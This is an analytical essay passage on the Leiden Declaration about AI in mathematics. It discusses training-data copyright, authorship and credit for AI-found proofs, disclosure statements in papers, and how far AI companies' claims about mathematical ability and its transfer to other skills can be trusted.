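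Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. One of the pirate collections involved, Library Genesis, is a well-known source of scientific textbooks, so the copied books very probably included mathematics books. But the settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, and preprint authors hardly ever register their work. Without timely registration, they can't claim the fixed damages that made the case so expensive for Anthropic, and would have to prove how much money they lost when a free paper was copied. Authors who have transferred their copyright to a journal usually can't sue, because the claim belongs to the publisher.

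On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the AI developer ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a rival research service, when it trained a legal search tool on them. The closest equivalent in mathematics would be a company that trained on the reviews in MathSciNet, the American Mathematical Society's database of published research, to build a competing database. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling decides little about a chatbot trained on the papers themselves.

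None of these cases concerned research papers, and the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. Other countries have different rules. Baack and colleagues note that the European Union and Japan allow training without permission under certain restrictions. In the EU, for example, rights holders can opt out of commercial uses by reserving their rights in a form that programs can read.

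### Consent, licences and payment

The declaration asks learned societies to protect authors' rights by developing sample licensing agreements. It says in one sentence that nobody should use material as training data without consent and that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. These rules conflict when an author has never expressed a preference, because the first forbids a company from using the paper and the second allows it. Most authors will probably never express a preference, so a society that drafts an agreement has to choose between the rules.

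Licences for AI training already exist. CCC (2025), a US organisation that licenses published works on behalf of rights holders, announced a voluntary collective licence in March 2025. According to CCC's guidance, the licence permits outputs such as short summaries, short quotations and answers based on subject matter learned from the works, but not outputs substantially similar to the originals. A new proof that uses a theorem from a licensed paper would presumably be allowed, with or without a citation. A mathematical society could ask for its own agreement to require that a developer's system cite sources, which copyright law does not require. It would be difficult to get companies to sign, because they can download most of the same mathematics from arXiv.

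arXiv could also charge for bulk access. In May 2026 David Farmer argued on its mailing list, in *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits* (2026), that the popularity of AI agents was no reason not to charge companies that make money from the data. Avoiding arXiv would not help individual authors much. The University of California Academic Senate, in a workgroup report on AI, concludes that open and closed articles alike become available for training, but that open access at least lets authors keep their copyright.

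The declaration also asks governments to strengthen legal protections for authors, but doesn't specify which protections. Extending copyright to theorems would seriously harm mathematicians, who use one another's results all the time. Requiring AI developers to disclose their training data would be more useful, because authors who refuse to let their work be used for training can't enforce that refusal if they don't know who has used it.

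### Objections from Gowers and Bachman

Timothy Gowers thinks the recommendation on authors' rights suits a world in which mathematicians publish mainly in journals. Almost everything now appears on arXiv first, and he thinks an author who has put a paper on the internet cannot reasonably ask people not to train on it. He is right that an opt-out in a publishing agreement would achieve little, since it would not bind a company that downloads the preprint. But putting a paper online does not give readers every right over it, as arXiv's default licence makes clear. arXiv could add a question about training to its submission form, and developers could filter papers by the answer, just as the Common Pile's compilers filtered them by licence. This would work only for new papers and would depend on developers being willing to comply.

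Gowers also asks which of an author's rights AI training violates. He argues that mathematicians are usually delighted when other people learn from their articles, so anyone who objects to a machine doing the same must have a reason not to want machines to get better at mathematics. He can imagine such reasons, including the fear that mathematical ability will carry over to more dangerous kinds of reasoning.

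Another possible reason is that people who learn from a paper tend to cite it, referee other papers and publish work that the author can use in turn, whereas a company can train on the paper, sell access to the resulting model and keep its workings secret. An author could object to this and still be happy for machines to improve. But this is a better argument for citation and openness than for consent. Authors have never been able to choose their human readers, and a company that cited its sources and published its models would meet most of the objection. Such a company would still not satisfy mathematicians who object to their work being used for weapons.

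In a piece also titled *The Leiden Declaration*, David Bachman, a mathematician who writes about AI, agrees that developers must deal with missing citations. But he argues that proven mathematics is a product of humanity, and that faster progress may require some loss of individual credit. Copyright law already treats theorems much as he would like. It is less clear why progress should require anyone to lose credit, since adding a reference does not slow down a discovery and makes the proof easier to check. If mathematics belongs to humanity, as he argues, people also have good reason to object when a company builds a closed model from it and charges them for access.

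Bachman also argues that mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not the earlier results on which those depend. As AI-generated proofs build on one another, human work will therefore receive a shrinking share of citations even if every model cites perfectly. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges researchers by citation counts, and the declaration has no remedy for it. Readers can still trace earlier work by following references from paper to paper, but a missing reference can keep them from finding the work it leads to. The custom of citing only direct sources therefore makes proper citation by AI systems more important.

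Formal proofs could preserve more of the history. Lean records which theorems each proof uses, so a program can trace a result back through Mathlib, whose files list their authors. The program would find only logical dependencies, though, and would miss arguments that are only similar, such as the unit distance proof and Ellenberg and Venkatesh's earlier argument.

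## Who gets credit, and how AI use is disclosed

Mathematicians who sign a paper claim its results as their own work and agree to answer for any mistakes. These two roles seldom needed to be separated when the people who found a proof were nearly always the ones who published it. When an AI system finds a proof, there may be nobody to credit with the discovery, but readers still need someone to contact about errors.

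### Three ways to sign a paper

The working group wants only humans to be named as authors. The Leiden Declaration states that "credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans within the mathematical community" and that nobody should give either to automated systems. A separate item makes human authors solely responsible for correctness and for complete and accurate citations. The group adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. This is true of the unit distance proof, which relied on decades of work in number theory. But mathematicians don't list the people whose theorems they use as co-authors, so this labour is a reason to cite earlier work, such as Golod and Shafarevich's, but doesn't determine who should be an author.

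Most publishers also exclude AI systems, for a narrower reason. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, an advisory body for journals, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper (Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026)). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading publisher of theoretical computer science, has more detailed criteria, which Michael Harris reproduces in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Every author must be "an identifiable human being", have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and take full responsibility for everything in the paper. The ACM accepts pen names if it knows how to reach the person, but not collective authors.

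OpenAI signs its papers as a company, so the unit distance paper has a single author, "OpenAI". When a blogger at Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck objected that the result was an achievement of the whole company. OpenAI gave another reason when it released ten further results on 1 August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that naming people as authors of a proof that came wholly from an AI system "would misrepresent" what the system did and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

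*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. In November, for example, the company posted a Lean formalization and credited it to a Claude model. Anthropic claimed to have shown that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different, but mathematicians had not yet checked this, according to *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026).

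Each practice leaves something out. Naming a model in the byline shows where the argument came from, but the model cannot answer a letter about a missing reference months later, so in practice the company has to. Naming the company tells readers whom to contact, but not who checked the proof. Listing people gives readers someone to contact and puts those people's reputations at stake, but on its own it suggests that they found the proof.

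Some physicists tried to combine these practices in February 2026. Their preprint lists four theoretical physicists as authors, along with OpenAI's Kevin Weil, who signed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett, in *What does generative AI mean for science?* This puts an accountable person in the model's place. But the ACM would not accept someone as an author if they signed only as a model's representative and did not contribute to the research. Its rules also prohibit guest authorship, in which people sign work they did not do.

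### Does an author have to be human?

The working group's argument starts from the second of its five values, that specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness. The Leiden Declaration treats this link between credit and responsibility as the basis for judging mathematicians on merit. The link also encourages careful checking, because people who stand to gain from a theorem will check it more carefully if they also stand to lose from an error. A commenter on Harris's Silicon Reckoner post argued that credit should go to whoever will take the blame, and that blaming software is pointless because blame doesn't affect it.

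This is a good argument for requiring a human, or at least an organisation, to take responsibility, but it does not show that the same person deserves credit for the discovery. For example, an editor who publishes a dead mathematician's notebooks is responsible for transcribing them accurately but does not get credit for proving the theorems in them.

Timothy Gowers objects on credit. The unit distance solution "has not been credited to any human", he writes, "and nor should it be". He says the nine mathematicians who explained it did a wonderful job and that the model used highly non-trivial human mathematics, but he does not think either fact means a human discovered the counterexample. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres and later led a project to formalize his proof, shares this objection. Harris spoke to him at the International Congress of Mathematicians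 in July and reports in Silicon Reckoner that Hales also considers an AI system the legitimate author of the unit distance result.

Gowers and Hales are right about the history of this one proof. People at OpenAI deserve acknowledgement for choosing the problem, running the model and improving the write-up, but none of them had the idea of letting the degree of the number field grow.

Gowers then extends the argument to responsibility. He imagines a future AI system that reads the literature, picks its own problems, solves them and formalizes the solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts they are correct. He concludes that a human would have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. This conclusion is less convincing, because somebody must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, that the result is new, and that the paper names the people whose ideas it uses, none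 of which a proof assistant checks.

Critics of OpenAI's ten August results objected to how OpenAI credited earlier work, not to errors in the proofs. One result improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but the paper presented the argument as original. Miller accused OpenAI of "research misconduct", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

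Another result answers a long-standing question in group theory by showing that at least one group is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. Its main step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity instead. OpenAI had said in its press release that there had been no progress on the problems' main result for at least a decade, a sentence it later corrected.

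OpenAI had accepted responsibility for correctness. The declaration also makes authors responsible for citations, and the paper on packing balls failed to cite Miller's paper. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper. But because a company is the only author, it is unclear which person had the duty to find Miller's paper. If a professor had left it out, Miller could have complained to the professor's university, whereas OpenAI investigates complaints about its own work.

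Harris accepts that he cannot prove Gowers and Hales wrong. He argues that logic cannot settle who counts as an author, because authorship is a social convention that people decide on politically. He first appeals to the philosopher Michel Foucault, whose essay "What Is an Author?" treats the author as a category with a history. Foucault wrote that in mathematics a reference to the author is now barely more than a way of naming theorems.

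The essay supports the claim that conventions change, but it gives little support to a rule that only humans may be authors. If an author's name is only a label for a theorem, "OpenAI" or "Claude" would work just as well. The essay also understates how much credit matters, since universities hire people for the theorems attached to their names. Harris himself writes in his book *Mathematics without Apologies* that the way mathematicians apportion credit has real consequences.

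Peter Galison's history of particle physics, which Harris discusses in the same Silicon Reckoner post, is more useful. By the 1990s hundreds of people worked on a single detector and no one group could control the whole project, so physicists had to decide who would be named as an author. In 1988 the team building a detector at Stanford ruled that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper, and that its engineers would also be authors of the first. In 1994 the DØ collaboration at Fermilab, near Chicago, required its authors to spend twelve hours a week on a mix of tasks for the experiment.

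These rules are good evidence against OpenAI's claim that a human byline would misrepresent a proof that no human found. Many of the physicists named on a DØ paper had not made the discovery in it, but other physicists knew the rule, so they were not misled. Mathematicians, however, still expect the people named on a paper to have found the proof. Until that changes, anyone who publishes an AI-generated proof under their own name has to explain where it came from.

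In Galison's examples, authorship extends to more people, but never to a detector or a computer. Harris makes a separate argument about machines, that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he writes, the blocks would not be its author. He also asks why Gowers's autonomous AI system would intend to be a mathematician rather than a ballet dancer.

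The blocks are a poor comparison for a language model, because they would produce a proof only by extraordinary luck. OpenAI's model tried one construction after another until it found one that worked, and similar models have since proved other theorems. Such a search isn't luck, though philosophers can dispute whether it involves intention. The requirement also has little bearing on credit for a discovery, since someone who proves a theorem in a private notebook, with no intention of publishing it, has still found the proof. Harris calls the requirement his personal analysis and considers it beside the point, because he thinks mathematicians will settle the matter politically whether or not they accept it.

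Harris has a stronger example about responsibility. After a tank belonging to the chemical company Union Carbide leaked poisonous gas in Bhopal, courts spent decades deciding who was responsible for the deaths and injuries, but nobody suggested blaming the tank. The example rules out leaving Claude to answer for its own mistakes, but not OpenAI's practice, since a company can be liable for damage, and Union Carbide paid the main settlement.

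Harris is right that journals can choose whose names they print, but whether a person or a model found the argument is a matter of fact, and a paper should report it correctly whoever signs it. Accurate reporting answers much of OpenAI's objection. In the summer of 2026, for example, Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted separate preprints proving the same result in quantum cryptography. Humans signed both preprints and credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with finding the core ideas, as Scientific American reported. Neither preprint misrepresents the model's part, and readers know whom to ask about errors.

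People read bylines far more often than acknowledgements, so a hiring committee that looks at a list of publications will see Ragavan's name and may never learn what the model did. Another commenter on Silicon Reckoner would therefore list AI systems as co-authors. The human authors would take responsibility for the model's part, since the ACM already holds every author responsible for the whole paper. This would make the byline more accurate, but it would also put the name of a commercial product at the top of thousands of papers, and the working group already complains that companies use mathematics as advertising. Mathematicians have relied on computer algebra systems for decades without listing them as authors.

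Even if journals don't allow AI systems as authors, mathematicians can cite work signed by a company or a model, a point raised in a discussion on Silicon Reckoner. They already cite software manuals and anonymous web pages. Gowers and Hales could therefore attribute the unit distance counterexample to OpenAI's model in their own papers without a change in journal rules.

### Credit for explaining a proof

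The two cryptography preprints also make it harder to know what to reward. In the past, when two teams found the same proof, they had usually worked independently, and both had shown unusual insight. Two teams that put the same question to the same model may have received similar answers, in which case the order in which they post their papers mostly shows who asked first.

Gowers imagines that Person A gets a language model to solve an important open problem in a single attempt, and that formal verification removes any doubt about the proof. Person B then works to understand the solution and explains it so that other mathematicians can learn from it. Gowers thinks Person B should get "the lion's share of the credit". He compares this credit to the gratitude people feel towards someone who has written a beautiful textbook, rather than to admiration for talent or speed.

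He also wants this because his main worry about AI is that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts, leaving an enormous literature that no community understands. Mathematicians would preserve that understanding by explaining proofs, and they are more likely to do so if it advances their careers. He accepts that they would have to care less about who owns a theorem, and compares this to astronomy, where nobody minds that stars aren't named after astronomers.

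Under this proposal, most of the credit for the unit distance result would go to the nine mathematicians who shortened the proof and traced its sources. They did more for other mathematicians than the person who ran the model did. The proposal also fits the declaration better than Gowers's doubts about human authorship suggest, because Person B is a human who can take credit and responsibility for the explanation. An author who has had to explain every step is also more likely to notice a false citation.

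The proposal works less well when Person A does more than type a question. Someone might spend a year reducing a famous conjecture to a special case that a model can solve, and the reduction would then be the most valuable idea. It also doesn't cover people whose published ideas the model used, such as Miller. A clear explanation that left out his 2016 paper would only move credit from one group to another.

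Universities would find such credit hard to measure. A committee can check whether a candidate was the first to prove a theorem, but several people may explain the same proof well for different readers. Gowers himself expects humans to be better at selecting and explaining mathematics only "for a little while yet", and asks why some future version of ChatGPT could not write the ideal textbook for each reader.

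The blog Computational Complexity accepts OpenAI as the author of the unit distance paper, but treats a model that the company has released to the public as a tool. On that view, who counts as the author of a proof could depend on whether the model had been released when it found the proof. This distinction is reasonable if authorship depends on who chose the problem and checked the answer, because after a release those people no longer work for the company, but it makes little sense if authorship depends on who had the idea, since the model is the same before and after release.

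### What to put in a disclosure

The Leiden Declaration recommends that papers include a section titled "Tool and computational resource disclosure". It covers proof assistants, machine learning systems and other mathematical software as well as language models, and the working group expects the section's form to evolve. Authors who cannot find a satisfactory source for an idea should also say so explicitly in the paper.

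Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, gives more specific advice in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026). He wants authors to name the model, identify the theorem or section it contributed to, and say whether they used it to explore, prove or review. He warns that "proofreading" is vague because it can mean checking a proof or checking the English. He also wants authors to report money from AI companies and early access to their models, and to say so if they used no AI.

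For an imaginary paper that follows this advice, the section could read:

> **Tool and computational resource disclosure.** We used GPT-6 Astra through a paid subscription in October 2026. It found the proof of Lemma 3 on its fourth attempt, after three incorrect ones. We rewrote the proof and checked it by hand. We also asked the model to find earlier versions of the argument. It found none, and neither did we, but we cannot rule out that one exists. We formalized Theorem 1 in Lean, but not Lemma 5. Our prompts and code are in a public repository. The computer search in Section 6 took 40 hours on one desktop machine. No AI company funded this work or gave us early access to a model. We wrote the text ourselves and are responsible for its correctness and citations.

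A referee could use almost every sentence of the statement. The mention of Lemma 3 shows where to read most carefully, and the three failed attempts give some idea of how far to trust the model on similar steps. The sentence about Lemma 5 keeps readers from assuming that Lean has checked the whole paper. Authors could write the statement from notes in a few minutes, but they might struggle to reconstruct it from memory six months later.

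Some papers need only a short disclosure. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, opens *On AI Disclosures* (2026) with a short paragraph on his own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. He used it to find historical examples and legal precedents, to find words he could define but not recall, and to help with the bibliography. He wrote all the text himself. He argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure, and that researchers should treat it as part of their research rather than a chore.

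### What journals require

The declaration refers to material on AI from the International Mathematical Union's Committee on Publishing, the American Mathematical Society and the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. It says guidelines from such organisations should supplement the rules of individual journals. If a journal allows reviewers to use AI, the declaration says they too should disclose how they used it, and they should take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make.

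Bradford reports in *The Scientist* that most scientific journals bar AI systems from authorship, and that most of those that permit AI in writing and editing require authors to disclose it. Mathematics is moving in the same direction. Springer, one of the largest publishers of mathematics journals, told the editorial board on which De Bie serves that AI statements would become mandatory for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

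Rules of this kind have had very little effect elsewhere. Researchers at Peking University examined more than 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70% of journals had clear rules on the matter. Even among the papers they suspected were written with such tools, only one in 40 disclosed it. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), the study suggests that authors fear how readers will react.

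### How many mathematicians disclose

Mathematicians disclose AI use far more often, and disclosure rose quickly in 2026. In April, 4% of new mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In late November, Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new papers disclose AI contributions.

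De Bie looked more closely at a smaller group, opening all 152 papers that appeared in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, between 14 and 18 September. In 53 of them, the authors said AI had contributed to the mathematics. In eight more, they reported using it only for other purposes, such as language or figures, and in six they said they had not used it. The remaining 85, or 56%, had no statement about AI use.

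Because of those 85 papers, the overall share that used AI could be anywhere from 40%, if none of their authors used it, to 96%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks the reported third of papers with AI-assisted mathematics is probably an underestimate. This uncertainty is the best reason for his advice to include a disclosure statement even when there is no AI use to report. If everyone followed it, a missing statement would mean only that the author had forgotten it or was hiding something.

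The same problem affects the rise since April. Some of it must come from mathematicians using AI more, because the models improved greatly over those months. But some may come from authors who already used AI and began to admit it, perhaps because their colleagues were doing so. The declaration came out midway through this period and may have contributed to the rise, but these counts can't separate its effect from those of better models or new journal policies.

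De Bie also wrote individually to every paper's authors, about 300 people, and asked those without a statement to add one. He had received 33 replies when he published his results. Several authors promised to include a statement in their next revision, and an arXiv editor promised to look into the matter further. Some people explicitly refused to name the model they had used. Omitting the model makes a disclosure much less useful, because the number of correct answers in First Proof's October test ranged from none to nine out of ten, depending on the system.

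Compulsory statements would at least prevent omissions like those in the 85 papers with no statement on AI use, since a journal can return any submission that lacks one. It is much harder to check that a statement is true. An author who copied a proof from a chatbot and rewrote it carefully could claim to have used no AI, and a referee would probably have no way to tell. Links to the original conversations, such as the one in the paper on Erdős problem 1196, help readers check an author's account, but a dishonest author won't provide them.

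Journals therefore depend on authors having little reason to hide how they used AI. At present a young mathematician may have a strong reason, because admitting that a model found the main idea could make the paper count for less in job applications. Gowers's proposal would weaken that reason, because if committees gave most of the credit for an AI-generated proof to the person who explained it well, that person would lose little by naming the model.

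## The advice to governments on commercial claims

The Leiden Declaration's recommendation to policymakers is headed "Don't believe the hype". It warns that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and asks governments to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. The news agency AFP took its headline from that phrase on the day of release, as in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*.

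The clause and the declaration's warning about publicity rest on three beliefs: that companies overstate how good AI is at mathematics, that success in mathematics is weak evidence of other abilities, and that companies profit from exaggerating. A government should test each belief separately, since a company that profits from a claim may still be right.

### Why AI companies work on mathematics

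In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaProof, an AI system adjusts itself so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. It may need millions of attempts, so developers need a cheap and reliable way to score them. This is difficult for a business letter or a piece of advice. Developers usually collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, as Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Where and What to Reward?*

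Mathematics is easier to score. If a problem has a known answer, a program can award 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, though this sometimes rewards a lucky guess. A proof assistant avoids this by checking every step, and it also works on problems without a known answer.

At each step, AlphaProof receives a list of what it may assume and what it still has to prove, and it chooses a command for Lean. Hubert and colleagues deduct one point per command, so a proof with twenty commands in a row scores −20, and AlphaProof learns to prefer short proofs. Its neural network suggests promising commands and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search program uses both to choose what to try next. The network then trains on the results, which improves its suggestions.

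Mathematicians had formalized far too few problems for this kind of training, so Google DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate about a million problems from ordinary language. This produced the 80 million formal problems that AlphaProof trained on. Some translations changed the meaning, which would ruin a published formalization but does little harm in training. For example, if Gemini leaves out the condition that a number is odd, a true statement may become false. AlphaProof can still learn by disproving it, and Lean can check the disproof.

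The declaration calls this "an effectively unlimited source of feedback", but it is unlimited only for developers who can pay for the computing. AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

Companies spend this much partly because they hope AI's skill in mathematics will carry over to other work. In a column for Columbia University, Harris writes that the industry has committed extraordinary resources to the idea that mechanizing proof is the key to reasoning in general. Google DeepMind (2024) opened its announcement of AlphaProof by linking mathematical reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

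Famous problems also make good publicity because anyone can understand that mathematicians had failed to prove something for 167 years, while few readers can judge whether a new model writes better software than the last one.

### How good AI is at mathematics

When the declaration came out, Jim Portegies told Cursor that AI systems were very good at some parts of mathematics, such as applying ideas from one field to problems in another, but had much more difficulty developing new theories. He did not deny that they were solving problems that had defeated brilliant people for decades. The results of the following autumn far exceeded most people's expectations.

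In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Atlantico's *IA : la découverte scientifique devient industrielle* ("AI: scientific discovery becomes industrial", 2026) discussed the hypothesis alongside three Lean-checked results from the company. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which you choose true or false for each of *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

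In November OpenAI's AI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The method taught at school takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two square tables of numbers with *n* rows. The best exponent known before 2026 was about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple ones, all lie on a single line in the complex plane. If so, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about √*x* times a slowly growing factor. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several proof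 checkers had accepted every step. Innovation Insights mentioned the verification in its headline, *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026).

Hardly anyone expected this. According to Williams, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had told the Forecasting Research Institute there was a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems. Neither Tao nor the forecasters were promoting a model. A government that had taken the declaration's slogan as a reason to expect little from AI in mathematics would have been badly prepared for what happened in November.

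The advice to consult experts is sounder than the slogan. Mathematicians needed only a day to confirm that Lean's checkers accepted the Riemann proof. But forecasting is a different skill, and Tao's estimate was off by about 24 years. Ministries that consult mathematicians should therefore ask separately about what a system has already done and what it may do next.

In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had previously proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Readers could easily have mistaken this for most of a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. The article was right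 about the August result, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting the next three months.

Governments also need experts to explain what a correct result means in practice. AI systems spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so the new exponent could easily lead to extravagant predictions. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large matrices and leaves out constant factors. In earlier record-breaking methods, these factors were so large that nobody used the methods. A minister unaware of this might see that with 10,000 rows, *n*³ is a trillion and *n*^(9/4) is a billion, and wrongly conclude that computers will soon multiply matrices a thousand times faster.

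The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is just as easy to misread. For example, an algorithm that took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis. For 1,024 variables this is about 2^102 steps, still far too many for any computer.

The Riemann proof also does not settle Portegies's point about new theories. Tao had said in March that people prized the problem partly because a proof would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Claude's proof may contain one, but it is too long and rough for anyone to judge yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

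Press headlines differed on who had done the work. Romero and Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited AI, whereas Williams credited an Anthropic mathematician. A policymaker who read only the headlines could not tell how much Alpöge had contributed, and would have missed a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's draft hours after Alpöge's proof, and mathematicians are still checking it.

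### From mathematics to other abilities

Portegies said the limitations of AI were even greater outside mathematics. He told Cursor that companies like to suggest that a model which can solve mathematical problems can solve everything. Researchers have tested part of this idea by training models on mathematics alone and measuring their other skills.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same mathematical problems. One version learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions (supervised fine-tuning), and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The table gives percentage scores on four of their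 tests and, for imitation training, uses the version that did better in mathematics.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Healthcare questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two trained versions are almost equally good at mathematics, but only one of them still follows instructions as well as before. No one could have predicted this from their mathematics scores alone. The healthcare score rose by less than three points, while the mathematics score rose by more than 27. This is relevant to OpenAI's suggestion, when it announced the unit distance proof, that the same abilities would be useful in medicine.

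Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning had an index of 29%. Most of this comes from one test of conversational questions, on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, the index would be about 5%.

Yin and colleagues asked whether mathematics is a particularly good subject to train on. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Training on competition mathematics raised the score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.9, although the problems contained almost no programming. It also raised the win rate from 4.3 to 29.9 on a test of open-ended answers, in which another model judges the answers against those of a reference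 model.

Training on ordinary conversation with a reward model did just as well on programming as training on mathematics, at 82.3, and much better on open-ended answers, at 61.2. It also reached 79.2 on a standard mathematics test, compared with 79.8 for the copy trained on mathematics. There is therefore good reason to hope that mathematical training improves other skills, at least programming. But mathematics had little advantage over ordinary conversation, even for learning mathematics, except on the hardest competition problems. This supports a commercial explanation for the industry's interest in mathematics, which is that it is easy to score and impressive to announce.

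Results from other experiments differ on how far the benefits reach. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites a study in which training on mathematics improved results on logic puzzles by 13.35% but made programming results 3.23% worse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems brought accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while training on other subjects, including mathematics, left it at roughly 30%.

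Other evidence favours mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning, and found that mathematics transferred best to the other subjects. In *ROSS* (2026), further training on mathematics improved every programming and instruction-following score the researchers measured in a 35-billion-parameter model. The effect seems to depend on the training method, the model and the test, so a government should be wary of simple answers either way.

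These experiments do not show whether skill in mathematics carries over to other subjects in the largest commercial models. Huan, Yin and their colleagues used much smaller models and rewarded correct final answers, whereas the declaration discusses the assumption that theorem proving leads to general reasoning. Companies also train their leading models on many subjects at once, so a model may be good at both mathematics and medicine without having learned one from the other. AlphaProof, by contrast, is skilled only in mathematics. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but produces only commands for Lean.

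Another approach is to test the leading models directly on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground without steam. Each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The researchers kept only questions that were easy for people and on which a failure would look absurd.

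Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they required correct answers across repeated tries and all the questions in a group, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly has only an 89% chance of getting four independent questions right. But the chance of at least one error also grows with each question when people use AI for routine work, and an average over single answers doesn't show this.

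Kelly and colleagues contrast these failures with AI's success on the Riemann hypothesis. The contrast is good evidence that a brilliant proof does not guarantee reliability elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the models are bad at everyday reasoning, because the researchers deliberately collected questions that models had failed, and pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A government department considering AI to summarize letters would probably learn more from testing it on real letters than from either the Riemann hypothesis or the coffee mugs.

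The gap in everyday reasoning is also closing. SimpleBench tests models on more than 200 written questions about physical situations, social judgment and misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's operators used to state on its site that these people outperformed every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but have since crossed this out. Portegies's remark about AI outside mathematics is harder to defend now than it was in June.

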